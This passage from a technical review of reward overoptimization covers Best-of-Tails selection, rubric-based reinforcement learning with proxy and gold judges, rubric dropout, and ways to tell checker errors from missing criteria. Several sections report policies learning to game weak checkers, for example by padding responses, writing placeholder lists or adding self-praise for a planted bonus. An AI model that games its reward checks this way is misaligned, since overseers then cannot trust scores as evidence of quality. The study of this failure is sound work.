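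Tail excess has some practical advantages over ranking accuracy. Zero is a natural threshold for it, whereas a developer using ranking accuracy has to choose a cutoff. The width of the top band also shows roughly which values of n are at risk, since the top eighth matters most around n = 8. Width made little difference here, with an AUC of 0.972 for the top two answers and 0.976 for the top eight. But both measures need the same gold labels, and a developer who knows that a reward model ranks half of its pairs wrongly already has enough reason not to use it.

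### Judging the tail without gold labels

The third predictor in the table uses only proxy scores, so it would save the effort of labeling answers if it worked. Its AUC of 0.355 is below chance, though the interval includes 0.5. Proxy scores alone can't determine the sign of the tail excess, because swapping the right and wrong labels in a pool would reverse that sign while leaving every proxy score the same.

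Hsu and colleagues nevertheless use the shape of the proxy scores to decide how strongly to select. Their method, Best-of-Tails, first puts the rewards on a scale with a maximum of 1, then sorts the n answers to a question so that r₁ is the highest reward. It summarizes the top K of them, with K around √n, by the Hill estimate:

κ = (1/K) × Σ log[(1 − r_{K+1})/(1 − r_i)], summed over i = 1 to K.

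The estimate is large when the best rewards are much closer to the maximum than the next-highest reward is. With K = 2, rewards of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 give κ = 1.96, while 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90 give 0.16. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, meaning that many rewards are close to the maximum. Elsewhere, the term usually describes errors with no upper limit.

Best-of-Tails then chooses an answer at random, giving more weight to higher rewards. When κ is small, the weight is close to e^(r/λ), which strongly favors the top answers. When κ is large, the weight is close to 1 + r/λ, which favors them much less. At λ = 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight of an answer with a reward of 0.9 under the exponential rule, but only 1.1 times under the linear one. The reasoning is that strong selection is worth the risk when high rewards are rare, but mostly adds error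 when many answers already score near the maximum.

In their experiments, this avoided the declines seen with best-of-n and was often more accurate than always using the gentle rule. They reported a similar advantage on AlpacaFarm's open-ended instructions, where the gold scores came from a reward model.

The two papers don't directly contradict each other. The preprint tested a different measure of spread as a predictor of which combinations of task and reward model would fail, while Best-of-Tails adjusts the selection for each question. The researchers couldn't test Best-of-Tails itself on the public data, because those reward scores have no known maximum. Best-of-Tails may work well partly because it usually falls between two extreme rules, and not because κ identifies the risky questions. Measuring tail excess separately for questions with high and low κ would help settle this.

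Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers, which would include the 32-answer pools in the public data. They also warn that reward distributions with several peaks can distort the estimate. This could happen on questions with checkable answers if a reward model scores most right answers in one range and most wrong answers in another.

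## Training runs against rubrics, and the choice of gold standard

No program can check whether medical advice is good, so developers often train models for such tasks against rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. A language model, the checker, reads a response and marks each criterion as met or not met. The proxy score is the weighted share that it accepts:

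P = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a girl with chills, double vision and a congested optic disc. Two responses correctly diagnosed a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and each earned 18 of the 20 points in the original rubric. A revised rubric included a criterion for recommending an urgent scan, which only one response did, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. The proxy scores for the same two responses therefore changed from 0.90 each to 0.93 and 0.81.

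### A training run with two judges

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science prompts with rubrics. Every 20 training steps, they tested each model on new prompts, and two judges graded its responses against the same criteria. The proxy judge was GPT-4o-mini, which also graded responses during training. The gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. The medical test used 1,000 difficult prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians, and the science test used 368 research questions.

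In the medical run with the 8B model, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent. The average residual (gold minus proxy) went from −29 to −44 points. The gold score fell more steeply in science, from a peak of 67.5 percent near step 200 to about 46 percent at step 600.

Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap, because the gold judge may simply be stricter. A constant difference in strictness would shift every residual by the same amount, but it couldn't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. They acknowledge that this argument fails if the gold judge's errors change as the model's style changes. Late in training, the responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response reached the length limit. This makes a real loss of quality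 more plausible.

Each response's residual also equals the share of criteria that only the gold judge accepts minus the share that only the proxy judge accepts. At step 600 of the medical run, counting only the criteria that earn credit, these shares were 2.5 and 41.5 percent, which gives a residual of −39 points. The proxy judge rejected few criteria, so it had few chances to reject one that the gold judge accepted. But the rates of disagreement also differed, with the gold judge disagreeing with 47 percent of the proxy judge's acceptances and only 20 percent of its rejections.

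As a remedy, Yang and colleagues dropped a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. For the 8B model, dropping half raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. Most settings had only one training run, so the smaller gains are uncertain. With the 4B model in medicine, dropping half gave 26.2 percent in one run and 23.1 percent in another, compared with 23.2 percent for the full rubric.

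### Redrawing the run by proxy score

Training curves usually plot scores against training steps. To redraw a run as a residual plot, the analyst plots each checkpoint's average residual against its average proxy score. As with individual answers, a slope below −1 means the gold score falls as the proxy score rises. In the medical run, the gold score fell from 31.2 percent to about 28. If the proxy score rose by 10 points over the same period, the slope was about −1.3.

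Plotting the residual against the proxy score makes it easier to compare runs that learn at different speeds. The proxy score should come from the test prompts, as the gold score does. On the training prompts, the medical model's reward averaged 98 percent over steps 400 to 600, so plotting that reward would squeeze the late part of the run into a narrow strip.

However, the policy changes at every step, so each point describes a different model. Moving right along the proxy axis therefore means training for longer, rather than choosing a higher-scoring answer from a fixed pool. Two models can have the same proxy score but very different gold scores, as in these science results for the 8B model over steps 400 to 600.

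| Rubric during training | Proxy | Gold | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 87.6 | 50.4 | −37.2 |
| About 30% dropped | 86.7 | 56.8 | −29.9 |
| About 50% dropped | 86.9 | 57.4 | −29.5 |

A single curve of residual against proxy score can't describe all three runs, so a curve from one run may not predict the residuals in another.

The redrawn plot also hides how the residual varies among one checkpoint's responses. Suppose that at every checkpoint, a response that scores one point higher on the proxy also scores one point higher on the gold standard. Suppose also that each round of training raises the average proxy score by 5 points and lowers the average gold score by 2. The redrawn plot would have a slope of −1.4, even though the residuals within each checkpoint are flat. Best-of-n would improve the responses from any checkpoint, while further training would make them worse.

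Pooling individual responses from all the checkpoints can also mislead. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) pooled prompts and checkpoints and found that responses with higher rubric scores seemed to contain no more false claims, or even fewer, because hard prompts produced both low scores and many errors. After they subtracted each prompt's average across checkpoints, higher rubric scores went with more false claims (a correlation of 0.18). The share of claims that were false barely changed, because the responses also made more claims in total.

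To find out what training has changed, the analyst can save responses to the same prompts from an early and a late checkpoint and draw a residual plot for each. If the two calibration curves match, training has only made high proxy scores more common, as best-of-n does. If the late curve is lower at the same proxy score, the model has learned to write responses that the checker overrates more than it overrated the early ones.

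### Checker errors and missing criteria

A rubric can lead to a gap in two ways. The checker may accept a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. Let R be the score that a response would get if someone applied the rubric perfectly, and let G be its overall quality on the same scale. Then

G − P = (R − P) + (G − R).

R − P comes from the checker's errors, and G − R from what the rubric omits or weights badly. A gold judge that uses the same rubric estimates R rather than G, so its residual can show only the checker's errors. *Rubric Dropout* reports this kind of gap, because both judges graded the test responses against the same criteria.

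Mahmoud and colleagues studied both problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak checker and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. For comparison, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics. On the starting model's medical responses, the weak checker agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of criteria and the strong one on 92 percent.

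Every 25 steps, the study measured how often all three panel judges rejected the credit a response had newly earned on a criterion, weighting criteria by importance. With the weak checker, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. HealthBench scores agreed with the panel. They peaked at step 200 and then declined with the weak checker, but rose until step 350 and stayed near that level with the strong one.

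The share of false credit could have grown without the checker failing in new ways. Training may have made the real improvements first, leaving mostly the checker's existing mistakes to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three about equally common types: the checker accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, treated implied content as stated, or accepted a loosely related claim. The mix hardly changed during training. This looks more like selection for errors the checker already made than a breakdown on unfamiliar responses, although such broad categories could hide a change.

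Missing criteria remained a problem even with the strong checker. In the medical run that used it, the three panel judges compared the trained model's responses with the base model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without it. The same three models made both sets of judgments, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

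On scales from 1 to 7, judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9 percent for being correct or leaving something out. Average response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues think the imbalance in the rubrics encouraged this growth, but they didn't test this by changing the weights.

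HealthBench is a partial test of this explanation because 22.5 percent of its rubric weight is for correctness and things to avoid. On its prompts, the trained model's overall rating without a rubric was only 0.24 points below the base model's. Judgments with and without the rubric picked the same winner on 58.5 percent of the prompts where both had a clear winner, compared with 27.8 percent for the original rubrics. These results fit the explanation, though the prompts differed as well as the rubrics.

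The judges without the rubric still had instructions to rate conciseness, pay special attention to factual correctness, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. A different definition of quality might have produced a smaller reversal. Medical and science experts had checked how well the panel judges graded individual criteria, but not their overall preferences, so the evidence for the overall gold standard is weaker than for the one that shares the rubric.

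Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to choose a stopping point without gold labels. They measured how likely the model was, without the rubric, to write the responses it gave when shown the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score in all four main runs. But the panel used the same rubric, so this agreement isn't evidence that the measure can detect criteria missing from the rubric.

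### Rubrics refined on excellent responses

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the rubrics before training, focusing on the high-reward responses that matter most in their theory. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then revised it to distinguish between two responses. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the most elaborate version, GPT-4.1 revised the rubric four times, each time comparing the two highest-scoring responses from a pool generated by 16 leading models.

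They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each kind of rubric, using GPT-4.1-mini as the checker. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. HealthBench and PRBench, a benchmark of professional reasoning, provided separate scores.

| Rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
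| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

In longer runs, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly for models trained on the original rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair. When the rubrics were refined with four great and diverse pairs, the decline from overoptimization still came, but much later.

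Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to more accurate scoring of excellent responses. On pairs written by Qwen3-8B, the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences rose from 40.3 percent with the original rubrics to 47.9 percent with four diverse pairs. (They counted ties as errors, so a score below 50 percent isn't necessarily worse than guessing.) On pairs from the weaker base model, agreement rose less, from 66.2 to 69.8 percent. But four great pairs without the added diversity reached 49.2 percent on Qwen3-8B's responses and still gave lower win rates than the diverse pairs, so this accuracy can't explain all of the improvement.

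*RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics before training, and describes this as complementary to methods such as dropout that act during training.

### The same responses against two gold standards

In this invented example, a checker scores five medical responses from 0 to 100, and each higher-scoring response covers more of the rubric. One gold judge applies the rubric carefully, and another rates overall quality.

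| Proxy | Gold, same rubric | Residual | Gold, overall quality | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | −10 | 45 | −5 |
| 60 | 50 | −10 | 52 | −8 |
| 70 | 60 | −10 | 55 | −15 |
| 80 | 70 | −10 | 50 | −30 |
| 90 | 80 | −10 | 40 | −50 |

The residual is flat when the gold standard is the careful rubric score, and the checker merely scores responses 10 points too high. When the gold standard is overall quality, the residual falls ever more steeply, and its slope passes −1 between proxy scores of 70 and 80. The two highest-scoring responses might contain padding and false claims that no criterion penalizes. Collecting more rubric scores would only confirm that the first residual is flat. A residual plot depends on both the proxy and the gold standard, so an analyst could diagnose overoptimization using one gold standard and see no problem using another.

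Results from real gold standards differ in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-4.1's preferences between the base model's responses, and a second with added preferences between responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training against the second reward model raised the health win rate from 26.8 to 30.7 percent, but the HealthBench score stayed at 0.30. They suspect that the extra data trained the reward model to favor superficial features that GPT-4.1 also favors.

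In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues made the proxy by adding a bonus of 0.5 to a checker's rubric score for any response with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The gold score was the rubric score without the bonus. Each response therefore has a residual of 0 or −0.5, and the average residual is −0.5 times the share of responses with the feature. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare for the model to discover in the other two.

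Wang and colleagues also compared the trained models on outside tests. On a test of following instructions, the model rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7, while a model trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of responses, the model rewarded for self-praise scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. They suggest that the judge in such comparisons may share some of the preferences that the model learned to exploit.

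An analyst can look for missing criteria by having judges grade the same responses with and without the rubric. Putting both scores on one scale and subtracting the rubric score from the overall score estimates G − R without the checker's errors. If this difference falls as the proxy score rises, a more accurate checker won't fix the problem. Reading the responses with the largest differences may suggest which criteria to add.
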